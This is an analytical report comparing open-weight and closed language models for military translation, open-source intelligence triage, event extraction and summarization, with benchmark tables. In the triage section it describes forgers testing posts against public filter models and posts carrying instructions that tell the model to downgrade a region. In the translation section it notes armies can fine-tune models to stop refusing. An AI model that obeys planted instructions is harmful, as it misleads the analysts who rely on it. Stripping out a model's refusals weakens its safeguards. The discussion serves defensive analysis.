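Human raters scored no translations into English, the direction American and British analysts need most. Models are trained on more English than any other language, so they probably write it better than Ukrainian, but they still have to interpret the original correctly. The results apply more directly to a Ukrainian soldier reading a translated English repair manual.

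*Hy-MT3* gives scores from judge models for 20 language pairs in the 2026 test set. In the table below, the first number in each cell comes from a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, and the second from gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. All the models except Tencent's worked through the text step by step before answering. The minority languages are Tibetan, Uyghur, Mongolian, Kazakh and Cantonese.

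| Model | 2026 WMT test set | Mandarin to and from minority languages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, closed | 89.5 / 81.7 | 92.1 / 71.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, closed | 89.2 / 81.3 | 90.6 / 70.2 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, open | 92.6 / 83.5 | 92.2 / 67.9 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, open | 89.5 / 83.0 | 90.9 / 68.1 |
| GLM-5.3, open | 78.4 / 76.0 | 71.4 / 60.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, open | 84.1 / 80.2 | 73.1 / 55.3 |
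| Hy-MT3-30B, open | 85.6 / 81.1 | 83.9 / 70.2 |

DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came first, but it was also one of the judges. OpenAI's judge model also rated it and Kimi K3.1 Pro slightly above the closed models on the WMT texts, so favouritism probably doesn't explain the whole result. GLM-5.3 did badly although it is one of the stronger open-weight models overall, so a model's general rank doesn't reliably predict how well it translates. I would trust human scores more than any of these, but I see no sign in these results that the best closed models are well ahead in translation.

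A model's size matters less than whether it was trained for translation. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the 2026 entries automatically and put gpt-oss-20b, the base of EdgeRunner's laptop model, near the bottom in every language. *Lumen*, an open-weight translation model, ranked near the top alongside GPT-5.5, though it has only 14.8 billion parameters and its weights fit in a 29.5-gigabyte file. Tencent's smallest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored slightly above Microsoft's commercial translation service on Tencent's tests. A model that small suits a patrol that has to talk to allied soldiers without a network connection.

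The same ranking supports having linguists correct machine drafts. Translations that people made by correcting a draft came first or second in every language where they appeared, while those they wrote from scratch averaged thirteenth. However, the metric may simply give higher scores to text that resembles machine output, and only human scores could show whether it does.

Models with high average scores still make many translation errors. Tencent checked its previous 30-billion-parameter model on 5,000 real-world texts and found an accuracy problem in 56 per cent of the translations and an omission or addition in 21 per cent. Tencent says its new model of the same size cuts mistranslations by 43 per cent and omissions and additions by 74 per cent. That would leave something missing or added in about one text in 18. An analyst can probably accept that rate when sorting texts, but it is too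 high for a report that nobody checks against the original.

### Small languages and dialects

In 2025, the gap between closed and open models was wider in smaller languages. Gemini led Shy-hunyuan-MT by 8.5 points when translating into Estonian and by 14 into Icelandic, and human translators beat both models. But Claude 4, also a frontier model, scored only 47.8 in Icelandic, below the 57.4 of TowerPlus-9B, a small open translation model. The developer's choice of training data seems to have mattered more than the model's general capability.

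Tencent's own models show the same pattern. The previous generation covered 38 languages, and the new one covers 102. On 64 less common languages paired with English, the 30-billion-parameter model's score rose from 67.8 to 92.7, close to GPT-6.1 Sol's 93.8. On the minority languages in the table above, Tencent's 7-billion-parameter model scored 82.8 and Gemma 4 31B, a general model more than four times its size, scored 50.7, both without step-by-step reasoning. Judge models assigned these scores, and Kocmi and colleagues caution that nobody has established how reliable automatic scoring is for very rare languages.

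Machine translation doesn't work for some languages because they have too little text. In the 2025 round, systems asked to translate into Maasai, a language spoken in Kenya, often wrote Swahili instead. The human translation scored only 9.6 and the annotators agreed very little, so the Maasai scores can't be used to rank the systems. The results still suggest that an army operating where Maasai is spoken should hire people who speak it.

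Dialects are a different problem, because people speak them far more than they write them. GPT-4.1 scored 77.0 on translation into Egyptian Arabic, and Command A, an open-weight model from the Canadian company Cohere, scored 74.0. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.6, and several specialised translation systems scored below 5 because they tended to write formal Arabic. That difference would matter to an army broadcasting to Egyptian villagers. An analyst listening to Egyptian phone calls needs translation from the dialect, and a model that can't write the dialect may still understand a good deal of it.

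Still, the shortage of written dialect probably hurts understanding too, and a larger general model trained on the same public text would have the same gap. An intelligence agency has recordings of people speaking the dialect, which the model's developer lacks. Once the agency's linguists have transcribed and translated enough of them, it can fine-tune an open-weight model on the results. This takes a lot of scarce linguists' time, but it doesn't require training a frontier model.

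### Noisy speech and military language

In 2025, systems scored lowest on speech in most languages. The best system translating into Russian scored 77.0 on speech and 83.6 on news, and the best into Italian scored 71.9 and 86.1. The organisers transcribed 30-to-50-second YouTube clips with Whisper, an open-weight speech model from OpenAI. Whisper sometimes produced text that wasn't in the audio, and Kocmi and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to transcription errors. After a manual check, the organisers kept only about a third of the hard clips they had selected. Radio traffic with static and half-heard call signs would surely be harder.

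Newer general models might help here, since some can work directly from audio, without a transcript. Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists an entry from the company Dubformer that translates "the Video, Not the Transcript". But a unit's own recordings, which capture the sound of its radios and its enemy's accents, would also improve an open speech model.

*On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (Johansson and Riihonen, 2025), a paper for a NATO symposium, describes a NATO team that stressed the need for models to know military language and jargon. Johansson and Riihonen also asked Microsoft Copilot what it could do for armed forces, and its suggestions included translating intercepted messages. It summarized a handbook and a mission report well, but they didn't test its translation. The paper therefore shows that NATO is interested, but evidence of translation quality has to come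 from civilian tests. Those tests contain no operational orders or intercepts, and Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues (2026) report in *Who Watches the Watchmen?* that people disagree with translation metrics on kinds of text the metrics weren't trained on.

A glossary helps more than a better model with translating unit names and abbreviations. A Ukrainian report may use "OMBr" for a separate mechanised brigade, and a model that doesn't know the abbreviation will copy it or guess. "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them" reports the findings of the 2026 terminology contest. An army already has lists of its own units and the enemy's, and a retrieval system can give the model the right entries with each text.

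Slang is similar, but it changes. Russian soldiers call the dead "200s" and the wounded "300s". Current models have probably learned these terms from years of press coverage, but a code word that a regiment adopted last week won't be in their training data. Only someone following that regiment's communications can add it to the glossary.

A better general model should help most with negation errors, because the words are ordinary and the difficulty is reading the sentence correctly. A unit can also use more computing on each text. Wu and colleagues had each of two models write eight successive drafts of every text, then used a judge model to compare the drafts in pairs, 142 comparisons in all. They used closed models, but the procedure requires no new training and would run on open ones. A check that takes less computing may be enough to catch a dropped "not". A second model translates the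 text independently, and a linguist looks at the sentences where the two versions disagree. This misses any error that both models make.

Models may also refuse to translate an intercepted threat or an order to kill prisoners. The 2026 programme includes test cases for these refusals. An army can train an open-weight model to stop refusing.

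## Sorting open-source intelligence

Open-source intelligence (OSINT) comes from public material such as news, social media and journals. Analysts can collect far more of it than they can read. Suppose an intelligence unit wants to know whether a neighbouring country is moving air-defence missiles towards the border. The evidence might be a local newspaper's notice of a road closure or a soldier's complaint about cancelled leave, among 100,000 items collected that day. Triage means sorting those items by relevance and urgency so that analysts read the important ones first.

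A crawler downloads pages and posts, and other software deletes exact copies and groups near-copies, because hundreds of sites may carry the same news agency report. These steps don't need a large language model. A model then translates what is left, and a rough translation is usually enough. Next, the system gives a language model each post with a description of what the unit is looking for, and the model labels the post as relevant or irrelevant. From the relevant posts, it extracts who did what, where, when and with which equipment. The system ranks the results, perhaps putting events with several independent sources first, and an analyst starts reading from the top.

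The relevance step used to rely on keyword search, which is crude. *CMNIE* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology built a collection of Chinese military news. The team downloaded more than 40,000 articles and used a dictionary of event words to select about 20,000. People then had to discard about 7,000 of those because they were off topic, badly garbled or too complex to label. Those articles all came from military news sites. On social media, a search for "launch" would also return posts about phones and perfumes, and it would miss a soldier's post that his unit is "off to the seaside with the big tubes again".

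Small models suit this task because there are so many posts to process. If each post takes 200 tokens, including the instructions, 100,000 posts come to 20 million tokens. At two operations per parameter per token, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 3.2 × 10^17 FLOP to process them. A data-centre chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second would finish in about 13 minutes. A model that does 100 times as much arithmetic per token would take 22 hours on the same chip.

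### What a better filter saves

A relevance filter's recall is the share of relevant posts it keeps, and its false-alarm rate is the share of irrelevant posts it keeps. The table compares two filters with invented rates on 100,000 posts, of which 500 are relevant. The weaker filter has 90 per cent recall and a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, and the better one has 95 per cent recall and a 3 per cent false-alarm rate. In this example, reading a post takes 20 seconds.

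| | No filter | Weaker filter | Better filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant posts found | 500 | 450 | 475 |
| Irrelevant posts kept | 99,500 | 4,975 | 2,985 |
| Posts to read | 100,000 | 5,425 | 3,460 |
| Reading time | 556 hours | 30 hours | 19 hours |

Even with the better filter, six out of seven posts that reach the analyst are irrelevant, because so many of the original posts were irrelevant. The weaker filter saves the analyst 98 per cent as much reading as the better one. The better filter saves a further 11 hours a day, the work of one or two people.

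The better filter also finds 25 more relevant posts, which matter most when no other post reports the same thing. If five people film a missile convoy, the weaker filter will almost certainly keep at least one of their posts, unless all five use slang it can't interpret. If only one person can see into the depot, the weaker filter has a 10 per cent chance of missing that post, compared with 5 per cent for the better filter.

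A unit can reduce this risk by spending more time reading. Most filters can score each post, and the unit sets the minimum score for a post to be read. Suppose the weaker filter reaches 95 per cent recall if the unit accepts 9 per cent false alarms. Analysts then read 9,430 posts in 52 hours, 33 hours more than with the better filter. On these numbers, the weaker filter requires about four extra analysts. An army can hire four analysts, but at ten million posts a day it would need about 400, and a better model would start to look valuable.

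Published tests rarely measure these rates on real intelligence work. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) comes closest, with a test of how well models sort reports about cyber attacks, built from the daily work of Microsoft's threat analysts. Experts had sorted 488 articles, rejecting those with nothing useful and giving the others a priority score. Two closed OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini, then did the same job, as did two models fine-tuned on text about cyber threats. The models kept most of the articles that the experts wanted, but also many that the experts had rejected.

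All four are old, and none shows how a current open-weight model compares with a current closed one. Still, their mistakes were false alarms, which are less harmful in triage because they take up some of an analyst's time, whereas a missed report may leave the unit without a warning. That time can add up, though. According to Chen and colleagues, an analyst typically needs several hours to work through the incident in one article, so someone should glance at each article before anyone starts on it.

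### Extracting events and names

Once a post has passed the filter, the system turns it into a database record. For the sentence "The navy tested a new anti-ship missile in the Bohai Sea on Monday", the record should list the event (a test), the actor (the navy), the equipment (a new anti-ship missile), the place and the date. An analyst can then search for every missile test in the Bohai Sea this year without reading thousands of articles.

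Researchers score extraction by comparing a model's records with those of human annotators. The usual measure, F1, combines the share of the model's findings that are correct with the share of the correct items that it found, and is low if either share is low. To find an event, a model normally has to mark the word that indicates it, such as "tested", and name the type of event. Researchers score details such as who, where and when separately.

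In *CMNEE*, Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2024) published 17,000 Chinese military news documents in which annotators had marked 29,223 events. Their best complete system was built on BERT, a small open model from 2018 that can analyze text but not generate it. It scored 75.3 on events and 57.2 on details. They examined the errors in 50 samples. In nearly half, the system had missed an event or reported one that wasn't there. In about a third, it had found the right phrase but copied too much or too little. For example, it recorded "anti-missile system" where the text had "SAD anti-missile system", omitting the name an analyst would search for.

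Yu and colleagues ran a newer test that includes large language models. They used 13,000 passages, averaging about 60 tokens, in which annotators had marked names and the relations between them, such as which unit owns which ship. The table shows F1 scores on the 3,000 test passages. "Prompted" models received a description of the task but no training on it. The last row shows how closely pairs of human annotators agreed on a separate sample before experts settled their differences.

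| | Events | Event details | Names | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, open, fine-tuned | 70.3 | 47.9 | 71.0 | 50.2 |
| OneIE, a specialised extraction model | 63.0 | 53.9 | 70.2 | 19.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, open, prompted | 49.4 | 34.4 | 46.7 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5.1, closed, prompted | 39.4 | 31.8 | 46.5 | 24.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, open, prompted | 37.9 | 26.3 | 39.9 | 8.0 |
| Two human annotators | 87.4 | 74.6 | 86.9 | 72.7 |

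Fine-tuning on 8,000 labelled passages raised the events score of Qwen2.5-7B, a 2024 model small enough to run on a laptop, from 37.9 to 70.3. That was 31 points above GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025. Without fine-tuning, larger models didn't reliably do better. The 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 scored lower on events than the 7-billion-parameter version.

The comparison is unfair to GPT-5.1 because Yu and colleagues didn't fine-tune any closed model, so it had no chance to learn the annotators' habits. A model scores nothing for a phrase that is one word longer than the annotators', even if an analyst wouldn't care. When Yu and colleagues allowed up to two extra tokens around the right phrase, GPT-5.1 rose from 39.4 to 58.2 on events and DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 49.4 to 71.3. They didn't report this looser score for the fine-tuned models. The test shows that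 a few thousand labelled examples help more with this job than a newer general model does, not that a small open model understands military news better than GPT-5.1. A military can make those examples itself, as Yu and colleagues did with 20 annotators and five experts.

The event data may not be new. The numbers of passages and events exactly match those Zhu and colleagues gave for MNEE, a 2023 dataset with several authors from the same laboratory, although Yu and colleagues describe their collection as independent. If the passages were already public, some of the prompted models may have seen them in training. That would have raised the models' scores, so it can't explain their low scores.

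Even the best system fell 21 points short of human agreement on event details, which rules out using these systems to fill a database without supervision. The gap matters less for ranking, where the system only has to put a missile test above a military parade and an analyst will still read the original.

### ChatBIT and the 90 per cent claim

The best-known military model for OSINT is ChatBIT, which Zhang, Li and colleagues described in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (2024). The researchers came from the Beijing Institute of Technology, Minzu University and two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body. They argued that existing models made up too much to be used directly on military OSINT, so they collected about 100,000 dialogue records online and fine-tuned LLaMA-13B, an open model from Meta, to answer military questions.

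They compared ChatBIT with Vicuna-13B, a general chatbot that other researchers had built from the same Meta model. ChatBIT scored 2.39 points higher on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L.

All four measure how much of the wording an answer shares with a reference answer. BLEU counts how many of the answer's words and short phrases also occur in the reference. ROUGE-1 counts shared single words, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. If the reference is "The brigade moved north on Tuesday", the answer "The brigade moved south on Tuesday" shares five of its six words but gives the wrong direction. "Two days ago the unit went northwards", written on Thursday, is correct but shares only one.

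A gain of two or three points may mean that ChatBIT's answers contained more correct information, or only that their style was closer to that of military answers. Chen and colleagues ran into the same problem when they tried such scores on threat reports, where a sparse summary scored higher than a detailed one that the analysts preferred.

*PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024) gives two examples from the ChatBIT paper. When asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT described its work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna gave a wrong answer. When asked how a weapon's contribution to combat power relates to combat effectiveness, ChatBIT gave the fuller explanation. Both questions test general military knowledge. Neither these examples nor the word-overlap scores test whether ChatBIT can pick 500 relevant posts out of 100,000.

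News reports made ChatBIT sound much stronger by claiming that it reached 90 per cent of the performance of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best-known model. The figure goes back to LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023), in which a group of university researchers announced a chatbot of that name. In a test they called "fun and non-scientific", the researchers had GPT-4 grade several chatbots' answers to 80 questions. Vicuna scored 638 points in total, roughly 90 per cent of the 693 scored by ChatGPT, an OpenAI product older and weaker than GPT-4.

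On 1 November 2024, Cheung wrote that Vicuna had allegedly reached about 90 per cent of GPT-4's performance. The Vicuna announcement he cited had compared the model with ChatGPT, using GPT-4 as the judge. The same day, *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024), a Reuters story that quotes Cheung, reported that ChatBIT had outperformed models "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The figure may have come from him. *Chinese researchers build military AI using Meta’s open-source Llama model*, in Tom's Hardware, then applied the 90 per cent figure to ChatBIT itself and attributed the claim to the Chinese paper.

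In their abstract, Zhang and colleagues compare ChatBIT only with Vicuna, a chatbot from early 2023. The comparison shows just that ChatBIT's answers were somewhat closer in wording to the reference answers than Vicuna's were.

The reports also disagree about the base model. Pomfret and Pang name Llama 2 13B but date its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first LLaMA. Llama 2 came out that July. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (2025), a commentary from RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, also gives Llama 2 as the base. The ChatBIT paper's abstract gives "LLaMA-13B", so the base was probably the first version, which was more than a year old when the paper appeared.

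ChatBIT's weak point was its evaluation. Its 100,000 training records were an ordinary amount for fine-tuning; Vicuna used only 70,000 conversations and about $300 of computing. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, told Reuters that 100,000 records were "a drop in the ocean" next to the trillions of tokens in most training runs, but this criticism was mistaken because those trillions go into base models.

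### Designs, sales claims and actual use

ChatBIT was one of several Chinese projects. For *Artificial Eyes*, a report from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) searched PLA journals, patent applications, purchase records and contractors' websites for uses of generative AI in military intelligence. The table lists the main text-processing systems she found and the models their developers named.

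| Developer | Intended job | Models named | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| PLA War Research Institute, June 2024 | Turning internet text into records of political and economic events | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Patent application |
| PLA Systems Engineering Institute, September 2024 | Summaries of OSINT | GPT-4, Claude, Llama 2, ChatGLM-6B and others | Patent application |
| Ordnance Science and Research Academy, a state arms maker's institute, October 2024 | Support for the whole of intelligence work, from planning to evaluation | ChatGLM | Patent |
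| PLA Military Science Information Research Center, December 2024 | Chinese news briefs from English websites | Llama, BLOOM, ChatGLM, Qwen, Baichuan | Patent application |
| DataExa, a contractor | Processing and cross-checking OSINT, answering analysts' questions | ChatGLM, Llama, BLOOM, Qwen | Company statements and a patent application |
| TRS, a contractor | Searching OSINT, tracking targets, writing reports | DeepSeek | Company statements |

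Most of these models have public weights, including Meta's Llama, the international project BLOOM's model of the same name, and the Chinese models ChatGLM, Qwen and DeepSeek. GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude are closed. A patent application proves only that somebody designed a system, and the models it lists may just be options.

The contractors claim much more. DataExa says its model serves over 70 kinds of military task and can check whether intelligence is authentic. TRS says the customers for its OSINT model include the PLA's National Defense University and the National University of Defense Technology. It reported 2024 revenue of 25 million yuan ($3.4 million) from its whole OSINT business, which is small for a supplier to the world's largest armed forces. Haver didn't check any of the technical claims.

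The evidence of actual use is weaker. Haver found three likely purchases or attempted purchases of generative AI for intelligence work and 15 more that she couldn't confirm. She judges that the PLA is "likely" using DeepSeek's models for intelligence, but bases this on TRS's own claim to have supplied one. None of this shows how well the tools work or whether analysts rely on them.

In August 2024, the PLA's official newspaper argued that large models can draft intelligence briefs but can't replace fresh intelligence. That limit matters less in triage, because the posts themselves contain the new information. Haver also warns that a model built to conform to Communist Party ideology may slant the analysis. For the same reason, foreign users of Chinese open-weight models should probably test whether the filter drops posts on subjects that Beijing censors.

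American projects have used similar methods. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) describes Defense Llama, a model that the American company Scale AI built on Meta's Llama using military doctrine, the laws of war and Pentagon policy, and that answers in the style of the office that oversees American intelligence agencies. Meta's licence banned military use until November 2024. RSIS reports that the company then let American agencies and defence contractors use Llama for intelligence. A PLA researcher whom Haver cites wrote that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had started a programme in May 2023 to collect and analyse OSINT with generative AI. None of these accounts measures how much the tools help analysts.

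### Invented facts and planted falsehoods

A language model can add facts that aren't in the post. If a post mentions a brigade without naming it, the model may fill in the name of one that its training data places in that town. When the task is extraction, ordinary software can catch many of these additions. The system requires the model to copy every name, place and date exactly from the post, and a program rejects any record with a phrase that the post doesn't contain. This check works equally well with weak and strong models.

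The check can't catch a correct name in the wrong role. If one brigade shelled another and the model swaps them, every word in the record still comes from the post. A model that reads more accurately does help with this kind of error. A unit can also link each record to the original post, so that an analyst can compare the two before anything goes into a report.

Planted falsehoods are harder to deal with, because the model reads them correctly. Suppose the neighbouring country adds 2,000 fake posts about missile convoys to the 100,000 in the earlier example. The forger writes them to look relevant, so the filter treats them like relevant posts. The weaker filter keeps 1,800 of them, four times as many as the 450 genuine reports it finds. The better filter keeps 1,900, because it is more accurate at judging relevance but doesn't check whether posts are true.

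Fakes can also distort the ranking. If the system moves an event up whenever several accounts report it, a forger can use a language model to write the same story in 200 different ways, so that software looking for near-copies doesn't group them. Counting only sources with a long and independent record would help, but it would also lower the rank of reports from a new account run by someone who lives next to the site.

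Open weights also help the forger. Anyone who knows which public model the unit uses can download it and test posts against it before publishing them. The forger can also use these tests to find wording that makes the filter discard true reports. Fine-tuning the filter on secret examples makes this harder, though posts that fool the original model may well fool the adapted one too. A closed model is harder to study, but a forger can often still send it test posts as a customer.

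A post can also contain instructions addressed to the model, such as a line telling it to mark everything from a certain region as unimportant. The unit can limit the damage by running each post separately and allowing the model to return only a score. The instructions then affect only the post that contains them.

Haver found that Chinese military researchers worry about foreign agencies planting forged technical documents and deepfakes, and she advises Western agencies to prepare for the same from China. She bases this advice partly on a patent from the Ordnance Science and Research Academy that proposes using OpenAI's Sora, a video generator, to influence an adversary's decisions. This is evidence of fears and plans, and it doesn't measure how often planted material goes undetected. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the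 field, found that few studies test systems under attack or with human analysts.

A frontier model would probably catch some fakes that an open-weight model misses, such as a unit shown in the wrong uniform or a story that contradicts last week's news. But a careful forger leaves no mistakes in the text for any model to find. The analyst then has to look for other evidence, such as the account's history, a satellite image of the location, or a second witness who can't have copied the first.

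## Summarizing documents

Triage shortens an analyst's reading list, but a single document on that list can still run to hundreds of pages. A brigade taking over a sector, for example, might inherit a 300-page file of patrol reports, interviews and repair records. Its new commander may want a one-page summary by evening, before anyone has time to read the whole file.

### Three ways to summarize a long file

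The simplest way to summarize the file is to give the model all of it at once. The file is roughly 200,000 tokens, which many current models can accept. A claim on page 40 and its correction on page 250 are then both available to the model. But models use long texts less well than short ones. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments in which accuracy fell as texts got longer, and others in which models did worse with facts in the middle of a text than with facts near either end. Long texts also need a lot of memory, so a small server at a headquarters may not be able to handle the whole file.

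Alternatively, the unit splits the file into parts and has the model summarize each part, then combine the summaries. Block, Chen and colleagues (2023) used this method to get around ChatGPT's length limit when summarizing logs of intelligence-analysis sessions, so that one analyst could hand work over to another. However, the final summary can't include anything the first round left out. If page 40 reports 40 tanks, page 250 corrects the number to 14, and the summary of the later part omits the correction, the commander will read that there are 40 tanks. *A Large-Language-Model Framework for Automated Humanitarian Situation Reporting* (2025) describes a system that partly fixes this. It summarizes material by topic, but writes the final overview from the original paragraphs and keeps a link to the source of each claim.

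The unit can also ask specific questions instead of requesting a general summary, with retrieval finding the relevant passages. Retrieval suits questions like "When did a heavy vehicle last cross the bridge?" but misses anything nobody asks about. It also works less well when an answer depends on several passages. Banerjee and colleagues cut 609 news articles into 6,296 pieces and tested questions that each required two to four facts. The search was far better at finding one of the necessary pieces than at finding all of them. Cutting up documents also separates passages from their titles, authors and dates, so a sentence about a fuel shortage may reach the model with no sign that it is two months old.

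### Unsupported statements and omissions

A summary can make claims the source doesn't support or leave out something important. Researchers call a summary faithful if the source supports everything in it. To measure faithfulness, people or another model break the summary into single statements and check each one against the source. To measure omissions, they list the key facts in the source and count how many appear in the summary.

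A summary can score well on faithfulness but badly on omissions. Suppose a file has 20 key facts and a summary makes 16 statements. The file supports 15 of those statements, but only 10 of them are key facts. The summary is 94 per cent faithful but omits half of the key facts. Omission scores are also less certain than faithfulness scores, because a supply officer and an intelligence officer would list different key facts.

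Some statements in a summary are true even though the source document doesn't support them, because the model adds background from its training. That may help someone reading about science, but an intelligence officer needs to know what the report itself says. The developers of deepCOM, a German analysis tool, found that its summaries added too much outside knowledge in some settings. They settled on a version that mostly shortens texts by deleting parts of sentences.

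Omissions in a summary are harder to notice than unsupported statements. A reader who doubts a statement can check it against the source, but to find an omission, the reader would have to go through the whole file, which is the work the summary was meant to save.

A summary can also look complete when it isn't. Kumar (2026), in *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded*, had two DeepSeek V4 models write situation reports on five disasters from social media posts, and compared 261 of them with 121 reports from humanitarian organisations. For Cyclone Idai, one judge model scored the best machine reports at 0.827 out of 1 for coverage of the expected topics and the human reports at 0.821, while three other judge models put the human reports slightly ahead. But in the three disasters with the most data, the machine reports contained only 5 to 11 per cent of the figures in official reports from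 the same day. They also gave their date and issuing organisation less often than the human reports did.

Most of the missing figures weren't in the posts, so a stronger model couldn't have supplied them. The models seem to have accurately copied the figures that were there. Kumar checked 25 figures that software had matched between the machine reports and the posts, and 24 were genuine matches. To get better situation reports from such a system, an army should probably improve the inputs before looking for a better model.

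### Tests of open and closed models

*Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) offers the most useful comparison of open and closed models. It compares summaries by three closed and two open-weight models from early 2026 with summaries written by people. The table shows faithfulness scores, roughly the percentage of statements in a summary that the source supports, averaged over four automatic checking methods.

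| Source texts | People | GPT-5.4, closed | Claude Opus 4.6, closed | Gemini 3.1 Pro, closed | Qwen3.5, open | Kimi K2.5, open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese novels | 84.3 | 78.9 | 78.2 | 77.1 | 77.6 | 78.1 |
| Several news articles on one event | 81.6 | 76.3 | 75.8 | 74.5 | 75.3 | 73.7 |
| Videos of scientific talks | 79.8 | 74.8 | 74.3 | 73.1 | 72.6 | 72.1 |
| EU laws, in 24 languages | 85.0 | 78.3 | 80.3 | 78.7 | 78.4 | 77.9 |
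| Research papers, retold for the public | 68.9 | 75.2 | 74.8 | 75.1 | 72.9 | 72.4 |

Across all five kinds of text, the closed models averaged 76.4 and the open ones 75.1. People beat the average model by about 6 points on four of the five, a gap several times larger than the one between open and closed models. People scored lower on research papers because they explained the science with facts that weren't in the papers, and their score recovered once the checkers could also search the web.

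The absolute scores are probably too low. Human-written summaries of news articles scored only 82, and it is hard to believe that nearly a fifth of their statements lacked support. The checking methods likely reject some reasonable paraphrases. They also all ran on GPT-5.4, which may have raised that model's own score.

Human raters and judge models gave similar results. For each of 1,820 texts, three raters ranked the summaries without knowing who or what had written them. They preferred the human summary to the model's in 66 to 90 per cent of comparisons, depending on the model. They found the human summaries more informative and more faithful, but thought that GPT-5.4 and Claude wrote more coherently. When the five models judged one another's summaries, Qwen3.5 came second to GPT-5.4 for informativeness, and Kimi K2.5 came second to it for faithfulness.

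The models may have seen some of the published human summaries in training, so Liu and colleagues had people write 120 new ones. These beat the models' summaries on informativeness and faithfulness by a wider margin than the published ones had. But the writers had up to two hours per text, and a headquarters that needs 40 summaries by morning can't get them that way.

Longer documents seem to be harder for models. On a five-point scale, judges rated the human summaries more informative than the models' by 0.18 points for the shortest third of the research papers and by 0.54 points for the longest third. These figures average all five models, so they don't show whether the open ones fell further behind.

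In *DocScope* (2026), a test of question answering on long documents, closed models did substantially better than open ones. Only three models got more than 70 per cent right: Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The 12 open models included one with about a trillion parameters, so small size alone can't explain the gap. However, some open models were at least as good as closed ones at declining to answer when the document didn't contain the answer. This test is the best evidence against treating open and closed models as equal for long files, but it doesn't measure summarizing, where the gap could be smaller.

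*Towards a Holistic and Automated Evaluation Framework for Multi-Level Comprehension of LLMs* (2025), an older test on whole books, found that the closed GPT-4o was the most faithful model, but the open Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters beat Anthropic's Claude. *Large Language Models and Book Summarization* (2026) found that models often summarized *Hamlet*, *Ulysses* and a few other books better from memory than from the full text. Tests on famous books are therefore a weak guide to how well a model would summarize a brigade's patrol reports, which it has not memorized.

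Very small models summarize much less faithfully. *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning* (2025) compared two of Meta's open models on news articles and chat conversations. Depending on the type of text, the model with 1 billion parameters wrote unfaithful summaries in 64 to 83 per cent of cases, and the model with 8 billion did so in 17 to 30 per cent. A soldier with only a phone might have to use a model close in size to the smaller one, but a laptop can run the larger one.

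### How an assessment becomes a fact

Intelligence reports separate what somebody saw from what the staff infers, and they state how sure the staff is. Summaries can easily lose this. Here is an invented situation report:

> At 05:40 a patrol counted 14 trucks at the Torvik rail depot. Eight of them carried bridging equipment. A resident told the patrol that the trucks had arrived overnight from the north. We assess with moderate confidence that the enemy will try to cross the Lenna within 72 hours. Fog has grounded our drones, and no other unit has confirmed the count.

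And here is a summary that a model might write:

> A patrol counted 14 trucks at the Torvik rail depot, eight of them with bridging equipment. The enemy will try to cross the Lenna within 72 hours.

Every name and number in the summary is correct, so software that checks for invented ones would accept it. A commander might move the reserve to the river because of the second sentence, not knowing that it was inferred from one patrol's count on a foggy morning.

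To catch the error, a checker has to find the source sentence behind each statement and compare more than the event itself:

| What to compare | Report | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Event and time | Crossing of the Lenna within 72 hours | The same |
| Who makes the claim | The intelligence staff ("we assess") | Nobody |
| How sure they are | Moderate confidence | Stated as fact |
| What weakens the claim | One patrol, no drones, no confirmation | Missing |

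*Cross-Lingual LLM-Judge Transfer via Evaluation Decomposition* (2026) includes a checklist for judge models that covers much of this, such as whether the summary drops words like "may" or "suggests" and whether it attributes each claim to the person or study that made it. Checking the last row of the table requires reading the rest of the report, because the weakness of the evidence is stated in a different sentence from the claim.

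NATO's rules for intelligence reports rate probability and confidence separately. Probability is how likely the event is, on a five-point scale, and confidence is how far the staff trusts its own judgement given the quality of its information, on a three-point scale. Changing "will" to "will probably" wouldn't fix the summary, because it would put a probability where the confidence rating should be.

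Medical notes contain similar language, and *Possible or Definite?* (Du, Lu and Qu, 2026) measured how often models change it, using 1,200 clinical documents with 9,184 marked phrases such as "possible pneumonia". The open gpt-oss-120b and two smaller closed models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, summarized the documents for other doctors and rewrote them for patients. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and turned roughly two in five of the marked phrases into definite statements. Telling them to preserve uncertainty didn't fully prevent this.

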